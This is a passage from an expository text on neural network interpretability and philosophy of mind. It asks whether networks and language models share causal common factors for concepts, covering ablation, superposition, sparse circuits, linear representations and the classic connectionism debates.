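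In another experiment, Morcos and colleagues trained networks on images with randomly shuffled labels, which a network can learn only by memorising them. When they ablated units in random order, these networks lost accuracy faster than networks trained on the true labels. They explain that memorising uses more of a network's capacity, so a random deletion is more likely to remove a unit the network uses. This fragility is not a reliable test for lists, because a network that isn't a list can lose just as much on average. If a layer of 100 units handles 100 cases as a list, with one unit for each case, every deletion loses one case. If one unit handles all the cases and the other 99 are idle, a random deletion has a 1 in 100 chance of losing all 100 cases, which is also an average loss of one case.

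*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) explains part of the puzzle about selective units. In image networks, ablating one unit often had little effect on overall accuracy but considerably damaged accuracy on a few classes. If a network sorts images into a thousand equally common classes and loses one of them completely, its overall accuracy falls by at most 0.1 percentage points. Ablating single units also concentrated the damage on particular classes more than removing random mixtures of units did. For anyone looking for a common factor, damage per class is a more useful measurement than overall accuracy. Syst's rule for an initial b was identified by which strings failed together, and the total number of failures would not have shown that pattern.

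*Selectivity considered harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) reviews other ablation results, which are mixed. Dalvi and colleagues found that ablating units selective for linguistic features hurt performance more than ablating less selective ones. Amjad and colleagues found no such difference for single units but a mild one when they ablated units cumulatively. Redundancy could explain why the findings differ, as with the two copies of B. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) adds that ablation removes a unit from a network that was trained with it. The result cannot show how well the network would have done if it had never developed selective units.

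Many units respond to several apparently unrelated things, so they are not selective in the ordinary sense. Researchers call these units polysemantic and usually explain them by superposition, in which a layer represents more concepts than it has units and so has to reuse them. The first unit of the three-unit code is an example, since it is on for both "bachelor" and "harbour". Ablating it would damage inferences about both bachelors and harbours, so by Budding's standard it is not a common factor for either.

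It is also hard to show that a unit is not polysemantic. Plaut and McClelland discuss a study in which one neuron out of 850 responded strongly to a single face in a set of 27. The neuron might also have responded to many faces that the experimenters did not show. They make the same point about neurons in and around the human hippocampus that seem devoted to one person. By one estimate, each of these neurons responds to between 50 and 150 different objects. A unit in a language model that looks dedicated to bachelors in a few hundred test sentences could have many other uses elsewhere in the model's training text.

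### Do a language model's own axes mean anything?

Polysemantic units encouraged the view that individual units in language models are arbitrary and that only directions carry meaning. This view also has theoretical support for the residual stream, whose coordinates have no built-in role. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia et al., 2026) tests whether the native axes of trained models are arbitrary in practice.

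Their test relies on the fact that rotating the axes changes the coordinates of points but preserves the distances between them. Suppose one unit is on for "bachelor" and another for "violin", so the two concepts have the coordinates (1, 0) and (0, 1). If we turn the axes by 45 degrees, the coordinates become roughly (0.71, −0.71) and (0.71, 0.71). The distance between the points is still 1.41, but both concepts now have the same value on the first axis. If a model's native axes are no better than any others, a random rotation should not change how well single axes match something outside the model.

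De Varda and colleagues studied 12 language models from six families, with between 124 million and 3 billion parameters. Most were transformers, but three were Mamba models, which have a different architecture. To compare two models, they gave both the same 627 sentences and paired each unit of one with the unit of the other whose activity correlated with it most strongly. They then measured each pair's correlation on held-out sentences. With one small model, Pythia-160M, as the reference, the correlation averaged 0.27 on the native axes and 0.25 after a full random rotation. This drop, 0.021 before rounding, was about 8 per cent of the native score, and a drop occurred in all 12 comparisons. In the comparison with a copy of Pythia-160M trained from a different random start, the native correlation was higher, at 0.30, but the drop was about the same size.

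They then replaced the second model with human brains, using existing scans of people reading the same sentences. For each small region of the brain's language network, they looked for the single unit that matched it best. Rotation reduced the average correlation from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in another, drops of 17 and 27 per cent. These correlations are very low even before rotation, so single units predict little of the brain's activity on any axes, but all 12 models did worse after rotation in both experiments.

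The third comparison was with linguistic features that people can name:

| What the units had to match | Average advantage of native axes | Models with an advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Correct endings on made-up words | 0.038 | 11 of 12 |
| Grammatical sentences, in 12 kinds of construction | 0.018 | 12 of 12 |
| Category membership, such as caterpillars being insects | 0.046 | 10 of 12 |
| How strongly a word relates to each of six senses | 0.054 | 11 of 12 |
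| How pleasant, arousing and controllable a word's meaning is | 0.032 | 9 of 12 |

The native axes are therefore better than random ones, but they are far from the best. De Varda and colleagues used gradient descent to search for the rotation whose single axes best matched each target. On held-out data, this rotation beat the native axes for every model and every target, by a wide margin for other models and linguistic features and a smaller one for brains. A single rotation fitted to all 16 feature tasks did about as well as a separate one for each. They call the native axes "partially canonical" because random rotation worsens the match, which means the axes are not arbitrary, but the optimal rotation improves it, which means they are not fully canonical either.

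Training produces most of the preference. In Pythia models of five sizes, the native advantage averaged 0.003 before training, too small to distinguish from zero, and 0.014 at the end. It rose most late in training. One possible cause is Adam, a version of gradient descent that scales each weight's update separately and so treats individual coordinates differently from mixtures of them. De Varda and colleagues also trained simple linear readouts to recover the linguistic features, and the readouts relied on fewer units with the native axes than with random ones.

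De Varda and colleagues emphasise that an axis that beats a random one can still be polysemantic. The experiment measured correlations and did not ablate any units, so a unit of the residual stream could track a feature in several models without causing any of their inferences about it. The result still justifies looking at individual units, since they contain information that methods indifferent to rotation would miss.

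There is a stronger case for looking at single units in the MLP layers, because their axes are not interchangeable in this way. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP units break down a model's computation as sparsely as the components that sparse autoencoders learn. They also used MLP units to trace causal circuits.

### Training networks that are easier to read

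Researchers can change a network's training to encourage readable units. *First Experiments with Localist Language Models* (Diederich, 2025) describes a two-layer transformer with an adjustable "locality dial", which controls how much the model's attention concentrates on blocks of five neighbouring word positions. The model is called localist even though the dial does not assign one unit to each concept.

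The most developed approach restricts the connections between units. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, gradually tightening the limit until about one weight in a thousand remained in the sparsest models. A unit with only a few connections cannot easily help represent many concepts, and a concept spread over many units would need more connections than the model has.

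They then gave the models 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest set of components that could still do the task with everything else frozen at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than the ones they found in ordinary, dense models that predicted code equally well. Deleting a circuit from an otherwise intact model severely damaged the model's performance on the task.

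The circuit for closing strings resembles the first bachelor network. An early unit becomes active at an opening quotation mark of either kind. A second unit is positive if the mark is double and negative if it is single. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value, which determines the closing mark. The second unit thus encodes the type of quotation mark for every string in the task.

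The evidence for a shared mechanism is better in a second task, where the model must close a list with either one bracket or two. The circuit detects opening brackets and averages that signal over all the preceding text to estimate the list's nesting depth. Gao and colleagues realised that this average must shrink as the text gets longer, and predicted that the model would close long nested lists with too few brackets. The complete model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. Memorising individual cases would not be expected to produce such a regular error.

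The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable systems. For a fixed total number of weights, making a model sparser makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. A larger model with the same number of non-zero weights has smaller circuits and better predictions, but Gao and colleagues could not keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Barez and colleagues report the same limit in November 2026. Even in the small models, some units remained polysemantic, especially in the harder tasks.

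Researchers can work around this drawback by training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with learned translations between their activations. Gao and colleagues changed the sparse model's unit for quotation-mark type and translated the change into the dense model, which then became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar attempt with colons at the ends of lines had a weaker effect.

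The small circuits can also mislead. Drori (2026), in *Weight Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits, then applied the search to a nonsense task. The model had to follow a male name with "is" and a female name with "when". The search found a circuit of about 30 components that was right more than 95 per cent of the time, though the model had never learned this rule. In another test, the model had to complete sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him" or "her", referring to the first person. Drori ran the search only on sentences with one male and one female name. The search often returned a circuit that failed completely when both names had the same gender, although the full model usually got those sentences right.

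Drori attributes the problem to the search, not to sparse training. He also set the deleted components to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average values, and he suspects that using averages would have given larger but more faithful circuits. The problem is still serious for anyone looking for a common factor, because removing most of a network can turn what is left into a shared mechanism that the whole network never used. The decisive tests are therefore those on the intact model, such as the prediction about long lists.

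Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied individual weights without choosing a task in advance. They deleted one weight at a time from the complete model and recorded where its predictions changed in a large body of text. A language model then wrote a short rule describing those places. To test the rule on new text, they restored the weight only where the rule applied, and then only where it did not. If the rule is accurate, the first should undo most of the damage and the second very little. On their strictest measure, 15 per cent of the non-zero weights in one sparse model and 9.6 per cent in another passed, compared with 1.5 and 0.4 per cent in two dense models. Most of the non-zero weights in a sparse model therefore still have no short description of this kind. Some of the rules were also just lists of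 tokens, such as "200", "201" and "202", which show when a weight matters but not whether the cases have anything else in common.

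## Concepts as patterns over many units

Units that respond to a single concept seem to be rare in large language models trained in the ordinary way, so most concepts in these models are probably distributed. "Distributed" has several meanings, and only one directly threatens the idea of a common factor.

The philosopher Tim van Gelder separated some of these meanings of "distributed" in 1991, as LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations* summarises. In the weakest sense, a representation is distributed if it extends over several units, like the two copies of the bachelor unit B in the previous section. A researcher can delete both copies together, so the common factor is just a group of units.

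Van Gelder preferred a stronger sense of "distributed", in which the same units or weights represent several things at once. He called this sharing superposition, and his dissertation, *Distributed Representation* (1989), treats it as the essence of distribution. It comes in degrees, since two concepts may share only some of their units. Interpretability researchers now use "superposition" more narrowly, to mean storing more features than there are units.

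In a third sense, a concept is distributed if its pattern changes with the context, as in the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky's example of coffee, whose pattern in a cup differs from its pattern in a can. This is the sense that threatens a common factor, because the inferences may have no state in common. Suppose two units encode four premises:

| | Oscar | Elmer |
|---|---|---|
| is a bachelor | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
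| is a pilot | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |

The second unit is on for "bachelor" if the man is Oscar and off if he is Elmer. No later unit can detect "bachelor" by checking whether a weighted sum of the two activations exceeds a threshold. Whatever the weights, the sums for the two bachelor premises have the same total as the sums for the two pilot premises, so the bachelor sums can't both exceed the threshold unless at least one pilot sum does too. Another layer could still sort the premises, for instance with one unit for each bachelor, but that would only list the bachelors individually.

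Olah (2023) discusses a larger code of this kind in *Distributed Representations: Composition & Superposition*. Four on–off units can give each of 16 coloured shapes its own pattern, but a later unit cannot pick out most of the colours from a weighted sum of these units. A code with separate units for colours and shapes needs more units, but one of them is on for every red shape.

### Rotating a localist code

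Sharing units does not have this effect if each concept keeps the same pattern. If "bachelor" and "pilot" start with one unit each, a 45-degree rotation gives them the vectors (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Deleting the first unit then leaves (0, 0.71) for both, so the network can no longer distinguish the two concepts.

Removing a direction works better. The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates, and it measures how far one vector extends along the other. The dot product of the direction (0.71, 0.71) with the bachelor vector is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and with the pilot vector it is −0.5 + 0.5 = 0. To remove the direction from any activation vector, we multiply the direction by its dot product with that vector and subtract the result from the vector. This turns the bachelor vector into (0, 0) and leaves the pilot vector unchanged. A bachelor who is also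 a pilot has the vector (0, 1.41), and removing the bachelor direction leaves the pilot vector, (−0.71, 0.71).

As with the three-unit code in the first section, a later unit can detect "bachelor" with a weighted sum and activate "unmarried". A fixed direction can therefore be a common factor even though no single unit is. Olah calls this kind of distribution trivial, because rotating a localist code does not change its geometry. De Varda and colleagues found that rotation does make some difference in real models.

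The individual units in such a code need not mean anything on their own. Shea, in *Representational Development Need Not Be Explicable-By-Content*, describes a network that classifies colours. Its input is a series of light measurements, each written as an eight-digit binary number with one unit for each digit. A single 0 or 1 has no meaning apart from the other seven digits. Shea argues that hidden units are often like this too, so that a representation is distributed over units that are not themselves representations.

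A direction that detects a concept may have no role in the network's inferences about it. Suppose a list-like system has a separate unit for each of a hundred bachelors. The direction with 0.1 in every coordinate has a dot product of 0.1 with the vector for any of the men, and 0 when none of them is mentioned, so it detects bachelors perfectly. But removing this direction lowers the active unit's value only from 1 to 0.99, and the system still gives the same answers about all hundred men. Olah makes a similar point about a code with one unit for each coloured shape, in which a researcher could detect "red" although the code has no feature for red.

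### More concepts than dimensions

The rotated code still needs as many units as it has concepts. Superposition removes this limit. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, write an activation vector h as a sum of directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature:

h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + … + xₙWₙ

Here xᵢ is the strength of feature i, and Wᵢ is its direction. If every direction has length 1, reading feature i with a dot product gives

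Wᵢ · h = xᵢ + the sum of xⱼ(Wᵢ · Wⱼ) over all the other features j.

The first term is the strength we want, and the rest is interference. Interference is zero if the directions are all perpendicular, but a two-dimensional space can contain at most two perpendicular directions.

Suppose we store five concepts in two dimensions by spacing their directions 72 degrees apart, like the corners of a pentagon. In order, the concepts are "bachelor", "violin", "harbour", "candle" and "pilot". Neighbouring directions have a dot product of 0.31, and directions two steps apart have a dot product of −0.81. The network can reduce the interference between concepts by subtracting 0.31 from every reading and then applying a ReLU, which together act as a threshold.

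| Concept read | Only "bachelor" active | After the threshold | "Bachelor" and "harbour" active | After the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bachelor | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0 |
| violin | 0.31 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| harbour | −0.81 | 0 | 0.19 | 0 |
| candle | −0.81 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |
| pilot | 0.31 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |

When only one concept is active, the threshold removes all the interference, and a larger weight in the next layer can bring the 0.69 back up to 1. But the network misses any concept with a strength below 0.31. When "bachelor" and "harbour" are both active, the network detects only "violin". A better way of reading the concepts from the units would not help, because the vectors for "bachelor" and "harbour" add up to exactly the vector for "violin" at a strength of 0.62.

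How much this matters depends on how often concepts occur together. If the five are active independently, each half the time, two or more are active at once in 81 per cent of cases. If each is active 1 per cent of the time, that falls to about 0.1 per cent. Most concepts are rare (few passages of text mention a violin, for example), and researchers call such features sparse.

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress five features of differing importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were always active, the network stored only the two most important ones, at right angles. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, the network stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five as a pentagon. Networks without a ReLU at the output never stored more features than they had dimensions. Opposite directions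 cause little error because the interference is negative and the ReLU removes it. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) describes positive interference as the harmful kind, since it can make an absent feature look present.

The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that common or important features tend to get cleaner directions, while packing rare or unimportant ones together does less harm. If large models follow this pattern, researchers should find common concepts easier to isolate than rare ones.

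Interference also complicates the search for shared processors. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, point out that when features overlap, so do the connections between them. In the pentagon, "bachelor" activates the reading for "violin" with an effective weight of 0.31, although the network has learned no step from one to the other. They trained pairs of small networks from different random starts and found that only the useful connections matched between the two networks. In a more realistic version, accidental connections could be as strong as useful ones, so ignoring weak connections would not solve the problem. They call these results very preliminary.

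### How many directions fit

Large networks have room for far more directions than the pentagon suggests. Two random directions in d dimensions typically have a dot product of about 1/√d in size, which is 0.1 in 100 dimensions and 0.01 in 10,000. If we allow dot products of up to 0.2, a standard estimate guarantees at least e^(d/100) directions, which is about 22,000 in 1,000 dimensions and about 490 million in 2,000. The number depends heavily on this limit. If we lower it to 0.1, we need 8,000 dimensions to guarantee 490 million directions by the same estimate.

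Small overlaps can still add up when many features are active. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, consider m features of which at most k are active at once. To keep the total interference below a fixed limit, each overlap must be below that limit divided by k. Since typical overlaps shrink only with the square root of the number of units, the number of units must grow roughly with k². They prove that about k² log m units are enough to read each feature with a single dot product, and that nearly as many are necessary. The number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the number of units, but doubling the number active at once requires about four times as many units. A more elaborate, non-linear method of reading features needs only about k log(m/k) units.

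Garg and colleagues also show that the direction a network uses to store a feature can differ from the direction it uses to read it. Suppose a network stores "bachelor" as (1, 0) and "pilot" as (0.71, 0.71), which overlap considerably. It can still read "bachelor" perfectly with the direction (1, −1), whose dot product is 1 with the first vector and 0 with the second. Similarly, it can read "pilot" with (0, 1.41), whose dot products with the two vectors are 0 and 1. Each feature's storing direction has to be nearly perpendicular to the other features' reading directions, but not to their storing directions.

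A researcher who wants to delete "bachelor" in this network therefore needs both directions. Removing everything along the reading direction turns the bachelor vector into (0.5, 0.5), which the network reads as a pilot at a strength of 0.71. If the researcher instead measures the strength of "bachelor" with the reading direction and subtracts that amount of the storing direction, the bachelor vector becomes (0, 0) and the pilot vector is unchanged. The first method could damage other concepts, and the researcher might then reject a direction that really was a common factor.

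*Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026) estimates how much overlap real models allow by comparing the vectors that dozens of open models assign to their tokens. In one group of models, most unrelated tokens had length-adjusted dot products below 0.1. In the other group, the limit was above 0.2, and the vectors were too similar to suggest close packing of distinct directions. Directions tended to be further apart in larger models, rather than packed in as many as possible. The estimate assumes that concepts follow the same limits as tokens, which Guha describes as a hypothesis.

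### The linear representation hypothesis

According to the linear representation hypothesis, trained networks represent features as directions. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) divides the usual version into the claims that each feature lies along a single line and that an activation vector is a sum of a few such features out of a very large number.

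The main theoretical argument for the hypothesis is that networks compute mostly with weighted sums, so a later unit can read a feature stored along a direction in one step. Other kinds of storage would usually take more layers to read. The best-known evidence comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen". The arithmetic is not very precise. When Guha tried it on a language model's token vectors, leaving out tokens that contained "king" or "woman", "queen" was among the 40 nearest tokens but not the nearest.

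If both claims were true, a search for a shared state would only need to find one direction for each concept and show that the network uses it. There is evidence against the first claim and against the assumption that a direction keeps its meaning throughout a text.

### Features that need a plane

Engels and colleagues found that some models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which needs two dimensions. They call a feature irreducible if it can't be split into simpler features that either vary independently, like latitude and longitude, or rarely occur together, like different breeds in one dog. A day's position on the circle is irreducible because its two coordinates depend on each other and are usually both in use.

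The researchers tested whether models use the circle of days by giving them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29. The researchers then changed the model's activation vector, moving its position on the circle to that of another day and replacing the rest of the vector with its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as effectively as swapping in the entire vector from a prompt about the other day. When they tried positions between the days and inside the circle, Mistral's answer depended mostly on the angle.

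The natural candidate for a common factor here is a plane. A researcher who assumes a single direction could find only part of it and misjudge what it does. With the seven days evenly spaced around the circle, removing the direction perpendicular to Monday's would make Tuesday identical to Sunday, Wednesday to Saturday, and Thursday to Friday. Removing Monday's direction would alter the other days too. The better test is to rotate the state around the circle and check whether every answer shifts by the same number of days.

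Engels and colleagues averaged out the rest of the vector because other parts of it might supply the answer through a backup route. Their experiment therefore shows that the circle can carry the information, but not that the intact model always relies on it. GPT-2, an older model, also represents the days in a circle but can't use it for this task. It got only 8 of the 49 prompts right, about as many as guessing would give.

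It is unclear how common such features are. Engels and colleagues searched 1,000 groups of related directions in GPT-2 and found clear circles for days, months and years, but they could not interpret many of the other high-scoring groups. They revise the second claim of the linear hypothesis so that an activation vector is still a sum of features, but each feature may occupy a line, a plane or a slightly larger space. A search for common factors can likewise look for small spaces instead of single directions.

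### Directions that change during a text

A model's representation of a word can also change as it works through a problem. Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026), in *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, studied QwQ-32B, a model trained to write out long chains of reasoning before it answers. They gave it puzzles about moving blocks, and in some versions they replaced the names of the four actions with unrelated words, so that "pick up" might become "attack". The model solved 96 per cent of the ordinary puzzles but only about a third of those in the main disguised version.

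The researchers recorded the average activation vector for each action at regular points in the reasoning, then subtracted the average over all actions to isolate what was distinctive about each. The vectors for the same action under different names became more similar until about 7,000 tokens into the reasoning, when their similarity levelled off. Even in ordinary puzzles, the action vectors had almost no similarity to this shared form at first and moved towards it later.

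A search that took its direction from the start of the text would therefore miss the shared representation, or find the ordinary meaning of "attack" instead. A search after 7,000 tokens could find one direction for "pick up" under many different names. The representation changes with context, which makes the search harder here, but the later representation is closer to a common factor than the one at the start.

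To test whether the later vectors also affect the answers, Kharlapenko and colleagues added them to the model's activations early in the reasoning. This raised accuracy by up to about 10 percentage points for some sets of names, though the average gain was much smaller. Vectors averaged over all the sets of names helped most. Adding random vectors in early layers also helped, perhaps by disrupting the words' misleading meanings, but in later layers the shared vectors did better than random ones. The model also did better when each action received its own shared vector than when the researchers shuffled the vectors among the actions. Yet it kept reasonable accuracy even when all the actions received the same vector, so it must have had other ways to keep track of them. The results come from one model and one kind of puzzle, although the model's base version, which lacks the training in reasoning,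 showed similar changes when it read the same text.

Conversely, a direction that works at first can become misleading. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, looked for a direction that separates true answers to yes-or-no questions from false ones, mainly in the model Gemma 3 27B. Telling the model it was "opposite day" reversed their first version. They then included such cases when fitting the direction, so that it followed the truth in both settings.

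This improved direction still failed in long conversations. After a model discussed its own consciousness, the direction still sorted general science questions correctly, but it reversed on questions about the model's consciousness. In a script where two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the representation flipped back and forth as the speaker changed. Clearly fictional stories had much less effect.

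The direction still worked for general questions at the same points in the conversation, so it had not simply lost its meaning. It may represent what is true according to the role the model is playing. If so, the network could still have one shared component, but "factual" would be the wrong label for it. A lie detector based on the direction would then classify the role's false statements as true.

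Another experiment by Lampinen and colleagues is harder to reconcile with a fixed cause. They changed activations along a direction before the model answered, and in some cases the same change had opposite effects on the answer at different points in the conversation. They caution that this does not directly test the representations in their main experiments, because they intervened at different positions in the text from those where they had measured truth. Even so, a researcher who finds a direction with short prompts should repeat the intervention late in long conversations, and check that its effect does not reverse, before calling the direction a common factor.

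## The argument that distributed networks have no shared causes

Davies argued in 1989 that distributed networks typically have no causal common factors. He based his argument on Smolensky's coffee example.

Smolensky (1988), in *On the Proper Treatment of Connectionism*, looked for a network's pattern for coffee using a method suggested by the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn. The method subtracts the network's pattern for a cup without coffee from its pattern for a cup with coffee. If the units stand for simple features, the remainder might include hot liquid, a burnt smell and brown liquid touching porcelain. Starting with a can of coffee, a coffee tree or a man with coffee would leave a different remainder in each case. Smolensky concluded that these patterns for coffee have only a family resemblance, meaning that they overlap in various ways but are not identical.

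Davies reasoned from this that no single subpattern is present whenever the network represents coffee. An inference about coffee in a cup therefore starts from different activations than one about coffee in a can, and depends on a different but overlapping set of weights. So no single component mediates all the inferences about coffee, and a rule such as "if it is coffee, it contains caffeine" describes the network only approximately.

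A network with three hidden units shows how this could happen. Its output, "contains caffeine", adds the three activations, each with a weight of 1, and switches on if the sum exceeds 1.

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| coffee in a cup | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.5 |
| coffee in a can | 0 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| coffee on a tree | 0.6 | 0 | 0.9 | 1.5 |

No unit is active in all three cases. If we lower the first unit's weight to 0.4, the sum for the cup falls to 0.96 and the network no longer gets the cup right. The sum for the tree falls only to 1.14, and the sum for the can stays at 1.5, so the network still gets those two right. If a single component carried out the rule, we would expect all three conclusions to change together.

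However, the three patterns have the same total activation. The output depends only on this total, so raising the output's threshold from 1 to 2 prevents all three conclusions. We can also intervene on the hidden layer by removing the direction that weights all three units equally. The three patterns have the same component along this direction, and removing it reduces each total to zero. The network therefore has a shared cause even though no subpattern of active units is common to the three cases.

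Davies's argument therefore needs a stronger premise than Smolensky's example provides. That premise has to rule out every shared property that later units could use, including weighted sums. Some codes meet this condition. In the two-unit code for Oscar and Elmer in the previous section, no weighted sum separates the bachelors from the pilots, so a later unit cannot respond to "bachelor" in one step. A researcher has to examine a trained network to find out whether its code is like that one or like the coffee network's.

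Smolensky wrote that although the patterns differ, what they have in common is directly responsible for the network processing them in similar ways. In his view, their approximate sameness does nearly the same job as the exact sameness of a symbol in an ordinary computer program. He and Davies could therefore agree about the patterns and still disagree about whether approximate sameness is enough for a common cause.

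### The link to syntax

Davies connected the argument to what he called syntax. As Budding explains, he meant the physical properties of a state that determine what it causes. If one mechanism handles every inference about coffee, the states that engage it must share a property that it responds to. Davies thought that distributed networks lacked such a property, and therefore lacked the common mechanism.

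The same idea was central to a larger dispute about whether the mind could be a neural network. Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), consider the step from "John went to the store and Mary went to the store" to "Mary went to the store". The conclusion is literally part of the premise, so a computer that works on sentence-like symbols can use one rule for every sentence of the form "A and B". In the networks that Fodor and Pylyshyn describe, one node stands for "A and B" and another for "A". Training connects the two nodes because they tend to be active together, and a different pair of sentences needs its own connection. In Davies's terms, such a network is list-like for this step.

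Smolensky replied that this criticism applies to "ultra-local" networks but not to distributed ones, whose patterns have parts. The pattern for a cup with coffee, for example, divides approximately into a subpattern for the cup and another for coffee. Davies disputes this reply because parts that change with their surroundings may not give a mechanism anything constant to respond to.

Egan notes how similar the two arguments are, but they lead to different conclusions. Fodor and Pylyshyn were sure that human thought is systematic and concluded that networks are poor models of it, whereas Davies saw a threat to the everyday idea of a thinker. Egan also points out that a state common to many inferences need not belong to a language. In the coffee network, a total above 1 is common to all three cases, but the network has no grammar for combining it with anything else. A causal common factor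 would therefore not show that a network thinks in sentence-like symbols.

### A network that stores sixteen propositions

Davies's argument concerns inferences that share a concept. Ramsey, Stich and Garon, in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990), made a related argument about whole beliefs. They held that everyday psychology treats beliefs as separate causes. In their example, the detective Clouseau believes that the train is out of service and that the hotel is closed. Either belief might lead him to conclude that the butler did it, and he could hold both but use only one to reach that conclusion.

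To show that some networks have nothing like this, they trained Network A to judge 16 propositions, ten true and six false. It had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit, connected by 68 weights. Each hidden and output unit also had a bias, an adjustable number added to its weighted input. The first eight input units encoded the animal and the other eight encoded the property attributed to it, so "Dogs have fur" was 11000011 00001111. Backpropagation adjusted the weights and biases until the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one.

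Ramsey and colleagues then trained Network B in the same way on these sixteen propositions and a seventeenth, "Fish have eggs". Older models of memory stored each proposition as a separate node with labelled links, so someone could add the seventeenth without changing the rest. But Networks A and B differed in many places, and no particular difference corresponded to the new proposition. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether the representation of one proposition played a causal role in a given answer, because many weights and hidden units contribute to every answer and each helps to store many propositions.

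The comparison between the two networks is weak evidence for this. Networks trained on the same sixteen propositions can also end up with very different weights if they start from different random values. Swapping two hidden units, along with their weights, changes the list of weights without changing any answer. The differences between Networks A and B may therefore have little to do with the proposition about eggs. Ramsey and colleagues also inferred that networks storing the same proposition have nothing in common that a theory of networks could describe. Later experiments by Olah, Turner and Conerly count against this as a general claim, because the useful connections matched across small networks trained from different starting weights.

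Ramsey and colleagues considered whether a belief could be the activation pattern across the hidden units. Each proposition produced its own pattern, such as (21, 75, 73, 12) for "Dogs have fur". They rejected the idea because beliefs last. Most people who believe that kangaroos are marsupials have believed it for years, while an activation pattern disappears when the next input arrives. This is a good objection to treating the pattern as a belief, but not to treating it as a causal common factor, which only has to be present when the network draws the inferences in question.

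They also admitted that a network might store propositions separately in some undiscovered way, and that finding such a code would seriously undermine their argument. They thought it was up to critics to show that such a code was likely to exist. At the time, there were few ways to look for one in a sizable network, but interpretability methods now make it possible to look.

### Removing one item from a shared store

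Egan objects that Ramsey and colleagues move too quickly from "no discrete part of the network represents this proposition" to "the representation of this proposition causes nothing". The second claim follows only if a representation must be a discrete part of the network to be a cause, and they give no argument for that. A pattern spread over many units can have effects. This answers the claim that distributed representations cannot be causes, but it does not show that several inferences share a cause, because a network could use a different, causally effective distributed pattern for each bachelor.

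Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, challenged another assumption, that if the connections encoding one item are causally active, every other item encoded by those connections is active too. Their counterexample, as Egan describes it, is a very simple distributed network in which one can add or delete a single representation.

A network with two inputs, one output and two weights illustrates the point. It must store two items, the output 3 for the input (1, 1) and the output 1 for the input (1, −1). The weights (1.5, 1.5) produce the first output and contribute 0 to the second, while the weights (0.5, −0.5) produce the second and contribute 0 to the first. Their sum, (2, 1), produces both outputs. Each weight now helps to store both items, but subtracting (0.5, −0.5) still deletes the second item. The network then outputs 0 for (1, −1) and still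 outputs 3 for (1, 1). In a clear sense, the second item also played no part in the output for (1, 1), since its contributions of 0.5 and −0.5 cancelled out.

Network A is another example, because the code for "Fish have eggs" switches on two input units that are off for the other sixteen propositions. These units connect to the hidden layer through eight weights, which we could set so that "Fish have eggs" produces the same hidden activations as "Fish have scales". The network would then classify it as true. Its outputs for the other sixteen would not change, and restoring the old weights would delete the new proposition. So although training Network B did not store the seventeenth proposition in a separate place, a network with the same architecture could have stored it that way.

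A defender of Ramsey and colleagues could reply that items one can remove separately are not truly distributed. This reply is fair for the eight weights, which are reserved for eggs and would also affect the answer to "Dogs have eggs". It is less convincing for the two-weight network, which is distributed in van Gelder's sense, although Olah would call the distribution trivial. Whether the code counts as truly distributed matters little to a researcher looking for causes, as long as some change removes one item and leaves the others intact.

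We also should not expect that one belief can always be removed without affecting others, even in people. Egan gives the example of Henry, who wakes from a nap and has forgotten that he unplugged the phone. He also no longer believes that he unplugged something or that nobody can reach him by telephone. A network that lost one proposition but kept all of its consequences would be less like Henry than one that lost those consequences too.

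Another problem with Davies's condition is that it puts distributed networks in the same class as look-up tables. List fails the condition because each string has its own entry. On Davies's account, the coffee network would also fail, because its inferences use different mixtures of weights. But unlike List, which can do nothing with a string that has no entry, the coffee network can deal with a new case. If we give it a new item with the pattern (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), the sum is again 1.5 and it concludes that the item contains caffeine.

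One way to separate them is to ask whether a system's tendencies to draw the various inferences depend on the same underlying structure. The same bonds between a diamond's atoms, for example, make it hard and a good conductor of heat. This helps, but all of a trained network's inferences depend on the same set of weights, so we would still have to say how much of that structure the inferences share.

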